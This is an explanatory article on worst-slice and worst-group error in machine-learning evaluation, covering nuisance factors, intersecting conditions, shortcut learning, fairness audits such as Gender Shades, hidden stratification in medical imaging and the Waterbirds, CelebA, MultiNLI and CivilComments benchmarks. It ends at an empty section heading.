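# Worst-slice and worst-group error when nuisance factors combine

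## Nuisance factors, valid perturbations and slices

Worst-slice error and worst-group error measure a machine-learning model's error on the part of its test data where it performs worst. Average accuracy over a test set, the usual summary, can be high even when the model gets nearly every example of one kind wrong. Researchers use worst-case measures for image classifiers, medical prediction and language models, often alongside scores that compare a model's answers to the same item under different conditions. Failures are hardest to notice when they depend on a combination of conditions that are each harmless alone.

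A classifier that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds should label a mallard on a pond "waterbird". The right answer would be the same if the duck were photographed on a lawn, at dusk or slightly out of focus. Background, lighting and blur are *nuisance factors*, properties of the input that should not change the right answer. The example has been standard in the field since Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset around it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

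Which factors are nuisances depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that someone might want to classify birds by habitat, in which case the background would be relevant evidence and the bird's shape a nuisance. Someone therefore has to decide what the classifier is for before listing its nuisance factors. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe every input as having a set of attributes, one of which the designer picks as the label, leaving the others as nuisance attributes. For a mammogram, the label could be cancer or benign, and a nuisance attribute could be the hospital that took the scan.

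Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance more strictly, as any variable $n$ that affects the data but is statistically independent of the label $y$, so that knowing one gives no information about the other: $I(y;n)=0$. Blur fits this definition if photographers blur ducks as often as sparrows, but background does not, because ducks appear on water more often than sparrows do. Since backgrounds of this kind cause many of the failures, the looser definition is more useful for studying worst cases. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) separates the two ideas. Its "spurious cues" agree with the label at a set rate in training and only about half the time at test, while its data generator produces nuisance variables independently of the label. It also notes that variables that are independent in the population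 can still be associated by chance in a sample. In a small training set, for example, blur may happen to be more common in photos of ducks.

### Which changes count as valid

A *valid perturbation* is a change to a nuisance factor that leaves the right answer unchanged and the task still solvable. If a photograph of a mallard is so blurred that nobody could identify the bird, the right answer is still "mallard", but misclassifying it does not indicate a defect in the classifier. The common term "label-preserving", which *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) uses for a perturbation that changes the input but not the correct answer, covers only the first condition.

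Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used human judgments to set limits on how much an image may be altered. They showed about 2,000 participants images altered by one of eight transformations, including defocus blur, brightness, contrast and frost. For each transformation, they estimated the "human-tolerated range" within which people's decisions do not change. They measured visual change on a common scale, using a score based on existing metrics of perceived image quality, where 0 means no visible harm. The range yields two requirements that a program can check. Correctness-preservation requires that, within the range, accuracy on altered images not fall below accuracy on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the model to keep its answer, right or wrong, and is close to consistency. For artificial frost, the limits are a visual change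 of 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for prediction.

Hu and colleagues set these limits one transformation at a time, which is not enough for combined changes. Dusk and a mild blur may each leave the mallard recognizable but together reduce it to a dark smudge. One change can also offset another. Hu and colleagues observe that brightening makes objects harder to see in an already bright image but easier to see in a dark one. A test that combines perturbations therefore needs to check that the combination is valid, or it will count unsolvable photographs as failures of the model.

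The same problem arises when software generates the test images. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image-generating model to add weather effects and style changes at graded strengths. Strong settings sometimes destroy the object, so an automatic filter removes images that no longer show the intended class.

### Slices, groups and intersections

A *slice* is a subset of examples that share a stated property or combination of properties. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, write a slice as a conjunction of conditions, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". For the bird photographs, "background is water" defines one slice and "background is water and lighting is dusk" defines another. Slicing by a continuous property such as brightness requires dividing it into ranges first. Slices may overlap, so a blurred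 photograph of a duck on a pond belongs to both the blurred slice and the water slice.

An *intersection* is a slice in which two or more nuisance factors have given values. If background, lighting and blur each have two values, there are 6 slices with one condition, 12 with two and 8 with three, so 20 of the 26 slices are intersections. Adding a condition either reduces the number of photographs in a slice or leaves it unchanged.

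A *group* is a slice fixed in advance for training or scoring, usually one combination of label and attribute. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for every pair of label and attribute value. With birds and backgrounds, this gives four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water, and landbirds on land. These groups do not overlap. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) notes that the standard method of training for the worst group assumes each example belongs to only one group.

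Each of those four groups pairs the label with only one nuisance factor, so none of them is an intersection. A duck on a lawn at noon and a duck on a lawn at dusk fall into the same group, and averaging over that group hides a failure that occurs only at dusk. Studying one factor at a time is still common practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats its nuisance factor as binary and considers only one at a time, though it acknowledges that several can be active together. Covering all three factors in the bird example would take 16 groups.

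### Average error and worst-slice error

Cut a test set into slices that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Let $w_s$ be the share of the examples in slice $s$ and $e_s$ the model's error rate there. Then

$$\text{average error}=\sum_{s} w_s\,e_s, \qquad \text{worst-slice error}=\max_{s\in S} e_s,$$

where $S$ is the stated set of slices. Suppose that 90% of the photographs date from midday, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% from dusk, with an error rate of 12%. The average error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%, and the worst-slice error is 12%. A slice's share affects the sum and has no effect on the maximum. The sum also needs slices that do not overlap, since otherwise it counts some photographs twice; the maximum has no such requirement. Worst-group error is the same maximum taken over groups, and worst-group accuracy is one minus it.

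Worst-slice error depends on which slices $S$ contains. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) discuss fairness between demographic subgroups and point out that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the subgroup made up of exactly the people it misclassified. If $S$ may include slices drawn up after the fact like this, every model that makes a mistake has a worst-slice error of 100%, and the measure is useless for comparing models. If $S$ contains only the whole test set, worst-slice error is just the average error. Between these extremes, dividing slices more finely can raise the maximum but never lower it, because a slice's error is an average over its parts. A model scored on 16 groups will therefore tend to look worse than the same model scored on 4, and two worst-group figures are comparable only when they are computed over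 the same groups.

An evaluator can set a minimum slice size instead of listing slices. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) choose a set of attributes $Z$, such as background and lighting, and a minimum share $\alpha$. They find the highest expected loss over all subpopulations that can be defined through $Z$ and make up at least $\alpha$ of the data. (The loss measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. If it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the error rate.) This worst case equals a tail average, the mean of the expected loss given $Z$ over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples where it is highest. They use a minimum size because the intersections where a model does worst are hard to list in advance.

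It is a good answer to that difficulty, but the result now depends on the choice of $Z$ and $\alpha$, as it previously depended on the list. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of photographs. If $Z$ is so detailed that it identifies each photograph and its label, the worst-case error is 100% at $\alpha$ = 5% and 25% at $\alpha$ = 20%. If $Z$ is the background alone, the worst-case error cannot exceed the error rate on the harder background.

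Even when the set is agreed, the slice with the highest error is not always the one where the model could improve most. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable performance differs between patient subpopulations. Dusk photographs, for example, may be harder for both an ornithologist and a classifier to identify.

### Shortcuts, and conditions that are only unfamiliar or hard

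A nuisance factor can cause errors because it correlates with the label in the training data. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a classifier can do well by detecting water, but it then fails on a mallard on a lawn. A nuisance factor that predicts the label in training and that the model relies on is a *shortcut*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, instead apply the word to a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls the pattern in the data a "spurious correlation" and uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that pattern. Such a correlation may come from the world, as with ducks and ponds, or from how someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

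Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average loss over the training set, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. If water predicts the label in most of the training photographs, relying on water lowers that average. The average depends only on the losses, not on whether the model used the bird or the water to reach them.

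The usual test set does not help either. Developers normally make it by splitting one collection of data at random, so it contains the same correlation as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that testing on such data cannot show whether a model uses a shortcut or the intended rule.

Other nuisance factors cause errors even though they are unrelated to the label. Fog, for example, may be rare or absent in the training photographs. Wiles and colleagues use probabilities to define a spurious correlation by how the label varies with the attribute, and an unfamiliar condition as an attribute value that has zero or very low probability in training but appears regularly at test. Degradation such as blur can reduce accuracy even when it is common in the training set, because a blurred photograph holds less information about the bird.

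*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same attribute, background colour, can be correlated with the label, rare or absent in training, depending on how the experimenter samples the data. It also combines such shifts across attributes, so that one attribute is correlated with the label while another takes values absent from the training data. A mallard on a lawn in fog would be an example of such a combination.

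Which slices reveal a factor's effect depends on how the factor causes errors. If blur hurts accuracy on ducks and sparrows alike, the slice of blurred photographs is enough. A shortcut helps when the background agrees with the label and hurts when it disagrees, so the slice "background is water" combines many ducks that the classifier gets right with a few sparrows that it gets wrong, and may have low error overall. Separating the two requires crossing the background with the label, which is why the usual groups are pairs of label and attribute.

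### Sorting photographs and editing them

We can test whether lighting affects the bird classifier by dividing an existing test set into midday and dusk photographs and comparing the error rates, or by darkening each photograph and checking whether the answer changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call these stratified and contrastive evaluations, respectively. A contrastive evaluation computes scores within matched sets, each containing one base input and its modified versions. They also describe shifted evaluations, which report average performance on a changed distribution. Blurring every test photograph and reporting the new accuracy is a shifted evaluation rather than a contrastive one, because the average doesn't compare each photograph with its blurred copy. The same division appears in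 recent medical work, such as *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025).

Sorting uses real photographs and requires only that someone has recorded the nuisance factors. But slices differ in more than the property that defines them. Ducks photographed on land may be tamer and closer to the camera, and either difference could explain a gap in error. Some intersections may also be nearly empty, since few people take out-of-focus photographs of ducks on lawns at dusk. Editing keeps the bird fixed and can produce images for any intersection, but the edits have to be valid, and a classifier may not respond to artificial dusk as it does to real dusk.

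*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely what an edited item tests. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been had the nuisance factor taken the value $z$, with all else unchanged. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$. An ordinary dataset never contains both versions of one photograph, but it does permit a weaker check. Where the label causes the input, as a bird's species causes its appearance, an invariant predictor's outputs must be independent of the nuisance factor among examples with the same label. Veitch and colleagues show that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, in part because the distribution of outputs can stay the same even when changing the nuisance factor changes the outputs for individual items.

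For example, suppose a classifier sees 100 ducks on water and the same 100 ducks on grass, and makes 10 mistakes each time. Both background slices have an error rate of 10%, so comparing them gives no sign that the background matters. But the classifier may miss the same 10 ducks on both backgrounds, or it may miss a different 10 on each, in which case its answer changes with the background for 20 of the 100 ducks.

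## How averages hide a failing combination

A classifier can get every photograph in one intersection wrong and still have almost the same average error as a classifier without that fault, because each slice contributes its error rate multiplied by its share of the examples.

Suppose one slice makes up a share $w$ of the photographs and has error rate $e$, while the error rate on the rest is $e_0$. The average error is then $e_0 + w(e-e_0)$. Because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the slice can raise the average by at most $w$. For example, if a model fails on every photograph in a slice that makes up 0.1% of the total, the average error rises by at most 0.1 percentage points.

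Combinations of conditions tend to make up a small share of the data. If the conditions are independent, the share of photographs with all of them is the product of their separate shares. If each condition occurs in 10% of photographs, then two occur together in 1% and three in 0.1%. Real conditions are often not independent. For example, cameras usually need slower shutter speeds in low light, so dusk and blur probably occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

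### A worked example

Suppose lawns, dusk and blur each appear in 10% of a large set of duck photographs, independently of one another. A person can recognize every duck. A classifier misses every duck that is on a lawn, at dusk and out of focus, but has an error rate of 2% on every other combination of conditions.

| Photographs tested | Share with all three factors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 2.1% |
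| All that are blurred | 1% | 2.98% |
| All that are blurred and at dusk | 10% | 11.8% |
| Blurred, at dusk and on a lawn | 100% | 100% |
| One factor switched on, the other two off | 0% | 2% |
| The eight combinations in equal numbers | 12.5% | 14.25% |

Each error rate is 2% plus 98% of the share in the middle column. In 10,000 photographs, the average of 2.1% is about 210 mistakes, compared with 200 for a classifier without the fault. Chance alone causes larger differences between test sets of that size, so nobody would have reason to investigate.

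The error rate on blurred photographs is 2.98%, which is above average but misleading. A developer who saw it would conclude that blur is a mild difficulty and might add more blurred pictures to the training set, when blur does no harm without the other two factors. The error rate on blurred photographs taken at dusk is 11.8%, nearly six times the average. This is a real clue, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is somewhat worse on all of these photographs or fails almost completely on a tenth of them.

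Testing each factor alone gives an error of 2% for blur, dusk and lawns alike. Unlike the slice of all blurred photographs, the one-factor test contains no ducks on lawns at dusk, so even a million photographs would not reveal the failing combination. Testing any two factors without the third would also give an error of 2%.

The last row describes the same classifier on a different mixture of photographs, so two evaluators could report error rates of 2.1% and 14.25% and both be right. The balanced set makes the fault much easier to notice, but users whose photographs resembled the original set would not experience a 14.25% error rate. That average also doesn't show which combination is failing, since a classifier that made mistakes evenly across all eight combinations could have the same average.

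More factors make the problem worse. If $k$ independent factors each have probability $p$ and the classifier fails only when all of them are present, the error rate among examples known to have $j$ of them is

$$e_0 + p^{\,k-j}(1-e_0).$$

With five factors at 10% each, even a slice that fixes three of them has an error rate of only 2.98%.

### Passing every single-attribute test

Averages can also hide a failure in a common combination. Kearns and colleagues describe a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, so that each of the four intersections is a quarter of the whole. Their example classifier gives a positive label to all Black men and all white women, and to no one else. It labels half of each race and half of each gender positive, so it treats everyone equally by any test of race alone or gender alone. The differences between intersections cancel exactly in the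 single-attribute figures, whereas in the duck example they were only diluted. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, by analogy with the drawing of electoral districts.

Comparing error rates across the four intersections would not reveal this classifier's disparity either. Suppose the true label is also positive for half of each intersection. The classifier is wrong about the half of Black men whose true label is negative and the half of Black women whose true label is positive, and its error rate is 50% in all four intersections. The disparity appears in the *false positive rate*, the share of people whose true label is negative but whom the classifier labels positive, which is 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women. Crossing race and gender with the true label produces eight groups, four with an error rate of 100% and four with 0%.

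Kearns and colleagues built this example to make a point, and ordinary training might never produce one like it. To find out, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, trained linear classifiers on four datasets about crime, bar exams, student performance and income. One algorithm equalized false positive rates only across groups defined by a single attribute, and another did so across a very large family of subgroups defined by several attributes together. They then searched the resulting classifiers for the subgroup with the greatest unfairness, measured as the gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the subgroup's size, counted in true negatives.

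On three of the four datasets, the classifiers trained for single-attribute fairness did much worse on subgroups than those trained for subgroup fairness. The exception was the bar exam data, where training for single-attribute fairness also produced subgroup fairness. That dataset has only four protected attributes, but having few attributes doesn't guarantee this result, since the income data has three and showed a large gap. Still, on every dataset except the student one, reducing single-attribute unfairness also reduced subgroup unfairness, though by less than training directly for subgroup fairness. All of these measurements are on the training data, so they don't show how the classifiers would treat new people.

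On the crime data, where the task is to classify US communities by their rate of violent crime, the subgroup algorithm reduced the unfairness score from 0.026 to below 0.005 but raised error from 12% to 16%. A score of 0.026 could mean a gap of 26 percentage points for a subgroup making up 10% of the population. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats such gaps as a reason to audit intersections in addition to the standard groups.

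The best-known measurement on commercial systems is older. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three products that classified faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of faces contained few darker-skinned women, so they assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three as lighter and the last three as darker. The error rates in 2017 were:

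| People tested | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

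In this task, gender is the label and skin type is the nuisance factor, so darker-skinned women are a group rather than an intersection of nuisance factors. The same arithmetic still applies. They made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61.0% and 72.4% of the mistakes, depending on the product.

Face++ comes closest to the duck example. Darker skin made no difference to its accuracy on men, and among lighter-skinned people, the error rate was 0.8% for men and 6.0% for women. If these two effects simply added together, the error rate for darker-skinned women would be about 6%, but it was 34.5%. Anyone who saw only the 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people would have attributed to skin colour a problem that darker-skinned men did not have.

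The African parliaments' photographs tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose 437 members included both lighter- and darker-skinned people photographed under similar conditions. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, so image quality does not fully explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru caution that skin colour may not fully explain it either, because it could be associated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were uncommon in the training data.

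### Subsets that nobody recorded

All these comparisons require labels for the relevant attributes. If the duck photographs were labeled for background and blur but not lighting, the worst slice anyone could form would be blurred ducks on lawns, with an error rate of 11.8%. The combination with 100% error would still be in the data, but no one could select it without lighting labels.

Medical imaging has many such cases, because a single diagnosis covers conditions that look different. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognized subsets that affect a model's performance. For the study, a radiologist reviewed the mistakes that a published chest X-ray model, trained on a dataset of 112,120 images, made on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.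 Many of the cases the model missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

Drains were visible in 80% of the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the model by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. The drain is a shortcut that is present only after someone has made the diagnosis, so the model was weakest on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

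The same paper has an example close to the simple mixture arithmetic. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had called subtle. The subtle fractures made up 6% of all the fractures and, by those rates, about 4 of the 12 misses, though with so few cases the exact proportion is uncertain. In a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, a model did worst on degenerative joint disease, even though it was the most common of the three kinds of abnormality examined. The original labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal, so the model had learned from many wrong labels.

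Hidden stratification is still a problem in medical imaging. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information developers have about each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes the standard practice of slicing by recorded categories, because this cannot detect failures caused by properties of the image signal that nobody entered in the clinical records.

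### Benchmarks that average over new conditions

Aggregation can also distort comparisons between models. Researchers often train a model on data from some sources, such as a few hospitals, then test it on both similar data (*in-distribution*) and data from a new source (*out-of-distribution*). Across many models, the two accuracies usually rise together, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line. A harmful shortcut should raise in-distribution accuracy and lower out-of-distribution accuracy, so many researchers took the pattern as evidence that such shortcuts are uncommon in practice.

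Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the out-of-distribution data where the pattern reverses and models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. For each of seven test sets, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models with different architectures and settings. They recorded each model's in-distribution accuracy and whether it classified each out-of-distribution example correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of $S$ examples on which the models' accuracy is most negatively correlated with their in-distribution accuracy.

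There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each of the $d$ examples a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathrm{corr}\!\left(a_{\text{ID}},\,a_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\right)+\lambda\left(S-\lVert s\rVert_1\right)^2,$$

where $s$ holds the weights, $a_{\text{ID}}$ holds the models' in-distribution accuracies and $a_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}$ their accuracies on the weighted examples, both after a standard rescaling. The second term penalizes a total weight other than $S$. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for this search, tuned the method on another 20%, and measured the correlation on the remaining 20%. For each test set, they report the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

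| Test set | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (tumour slides) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 |
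| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 |

In the first row, three-quarters of the X-rays have a negative correlation, yet the whole set has a strongly positive one. This can happen because a model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on the subset and on the rest. If accuracy on the remaining quarter rises steeply from the weakest models to the strongest, while accuracy on the subset falls only gently, overall accuracy rises. (A plot of the same subset gives its correlation as −0.60, which does not affect this explanation.) An aggregate comparison can therefore hide a negative correlation in a slice that makes up a large majority of the data.

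Two checks count against the possibility that OODSelect creates the reversal merely by choosing examples on which better models do worse, much as one could create a failing subgroup by collecting everyone a classifier got wrong. First, the reversal also appears in models not used in the search, even those from a different family of architectures, although its strength changes. Second, the examples that models most often misclassify generally have a correlation near zero or only moderately negative in the smaller subsets, so OODSelect is not simply collecting hard or mislabelled cases.

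It is less clear what the examples in a subset have in common. In the wildlife data, OODSelect tended to pick partly hidden bobcats and infrared images and to leave out centred bobcats in daylight, which suggests that familiar nuisance factors were involved. On the chest X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest. But Salaudeen and colleagues had little recorded information for most of the datasets, and when they used language and vision models to describe the subsets, the results were inconsistent. Unless the shared property is identified, a hospital cannot tell which of its new patients belong to the subset. The experiment also does not separate the effects of single factors from those of combinations.

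Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). This is possible, but a correlation of −0.3 means only that better models tend to do worse on the subset, with many exceptions. A reversed ranking also doesn't imply low accuracy, and on the tumour slides every model still did better than chance on the selected examples. The reversal is specific to models trained on the in-distribution data. General-purpose vision-language models, which were not trained on that data for the experiment, showed positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues decline to call these models robust, because their training sets may have included both the in-distribution and the new data, or neither.

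### How much weight a rare combination deserves

Users seldom encounter a rare combination, so it should have little influence on the score if every mistake does the same harm and the shares $w_s$ are known and will not change. If $c_s$ is the harm from a mistake in slice $s$, the expected harm per example is $\sum_s w_s e_s c_s$. Under those conditions, this is proportional to the average error, and a developer should simply reduce the average. For the duck classifier, reducing the error rate in the failing intersection to 2% would prevent about 10 mistakes in 10,000 photographs. Reducing the error rate everywhere else from 2% to 1.8% would prevent about 20, so the second improvement is better for an app that sorts holiday pictures.

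Kearns and colleagues similarly multiply a subgroup's disparity by its size. If their measure used error rates instead of false positive rates, the failing intersection would score only about 0.001. They tolerate disparities in very small groups because nobody can estimate those disparities reliably, which doesn't make them unimportant.

The argument for the average weakens when the shares can change. The duck classifier would have an error rate of 11.8% for a photographer who works only on lawns at dusk. The average error can also rise without any one factor becoming more common. If lawns, dusk and blur each stayed at 10% but always occurred together, the average error would be 11.8% instead of 2.1%, and a developer who monitored the three frequencies separately would see no change.

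Test sets may also represent groups in the wrong proportions from the start. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition. Microsoft's four error rates from *Gender Shades* would average about 2.2% if weighted by IJB-A's mix of people, instead of 6.3%. A group that is rare in a benchmark may still be exposed to the system often. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments that found African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches.

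Even if the shares are exactly right, average error counts every mistake equally, though some do more harm than others. If a mistake in the failing duck intersection were about 20 times as harmful as other mistakes, that 0.1% of photographs would account for half the total harm. Medical errors can easily differ by that much. An untreated collapsed lung is life-threatening, while one with a drain in place is usually benign, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that serious diseases are generally less common than mild ones. But they consider the poor results on degenerative joint disease unlikely to matter clinically, even though it was common, because it is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

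Harm can also accumulate on the same people. Dusk and blur vary from one photograph to the next, so most photographers would encounter the duck classifier's failure only occasionally. Skin colour does not vary this way, so a darker-skinned woman using IBM's product in 2017 was always in the group with a 34.7% error rate. The 12.1% average was a poor estimate of how well the product would work for her.

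## Waterbirds and other worst-group benchmarks

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a dataset that records the nuisance factor for every example and has enough examples from each rare group to score it. Sagawa and colleagues met both requirements in Waterbirds by making the images themselves. Researchers who study shortcuts were still reporting results on it in late 2026.

### Building the pictures

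The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 species that includes an outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues used these outlines to cut out the birds and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Oceans and natural lakes served as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird".

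In the training set, 95% of each type of bird has the matching background. In the validation set, which developers use to choose a model's settings, and in the test set, half of each type is on water and half on land. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, give the counts:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
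| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

*Just Train Twice* (2021) calls the two groups with matching backgrounds the majority groups and the other two the minority groups. The test set splits the backgrounds evenly, but its four groups still differ in size because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

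### Calculating the two scores

Mismatched backgrounds are much more common in the test set than in the training set, so unweighted test accuracy would not measure how well a model does on data like its training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set.

Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy is

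$$0.730\times 99\%+0.038\times 80\%+0.220\times 95\%+0.012\times 60\%\approx 96.9\%,$$

and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Counting every test image equally would give an average of 86.8%, so averages from two papers are comparable only if both use the same weights.

A classifier that always answers "landbird" would score 76.8% on average, and one that answers from the background alone would score 95.0%. Both would score 0% on their worst group. A classifier that also looks at the bird can therefore improve on the background-only average by at most five points.

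Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 baseline was ResNet-50, an image-recognition network pretrained on general photographs, then trained further on Waterbirds with ERM. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Checking each group's training accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the network had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning to handle new ones.

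Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on how long ordinary training lasts. After a single pass through the data, the network's average accuracy was 93.8%, only 3.5 points lower than after longer training, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Part of a large reported improvement over ERM may therefore come from a weak baseline.

### Benchmarks made from existing data

CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments use photographs and text that nobody created to test worst-group error, so researchers did not choose how large the rare groups would be.

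CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The label is whether the person's hair is blond, and the nuisance factor is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. "Not blond" is therefore the more likely label for both genders, whereas in Waterbirds the more likely label depends on the background. Always answering "not blond" would give an average accuracy of 85.1%. The groups contain 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

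Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used negation to create contradictions, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" predict the contradiction label. Crossing the three labels with the presence or absence of these words gives six groups. The official test set is available only through online leaderboards, which do not report accuracy by group, so Sagawa and colleagues shuffled the public data and made their own split.

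The CivilComments task is to identify toxic online comments, and the nuisance factor is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. For worst-group scores, most researchers use a version with eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and white. Of the training comments that mention Black people, 31% are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. Crossing each identity with the two labels gives 16 groups, and a comment that mentions several identities belongs to several groups.

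The table compares ERM's results on the four benchmarks. The CivilComments figures come from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Sagawa and colleagues. The models for the two text benchmarks are versions of BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Groups | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
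|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | 1,521 (second sentence follows, with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 16 | 1,003 (toxic, other religion) | 92.1% | 58.6% |

CelebA has the lowest worst-group accuracy even though its smallest group has about 25 times as many training examples as the smallest group in Waterbirds. Collecting more examples of a rare group may therefore not be enough if the other groups grow too.

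### What a worst-group score covers

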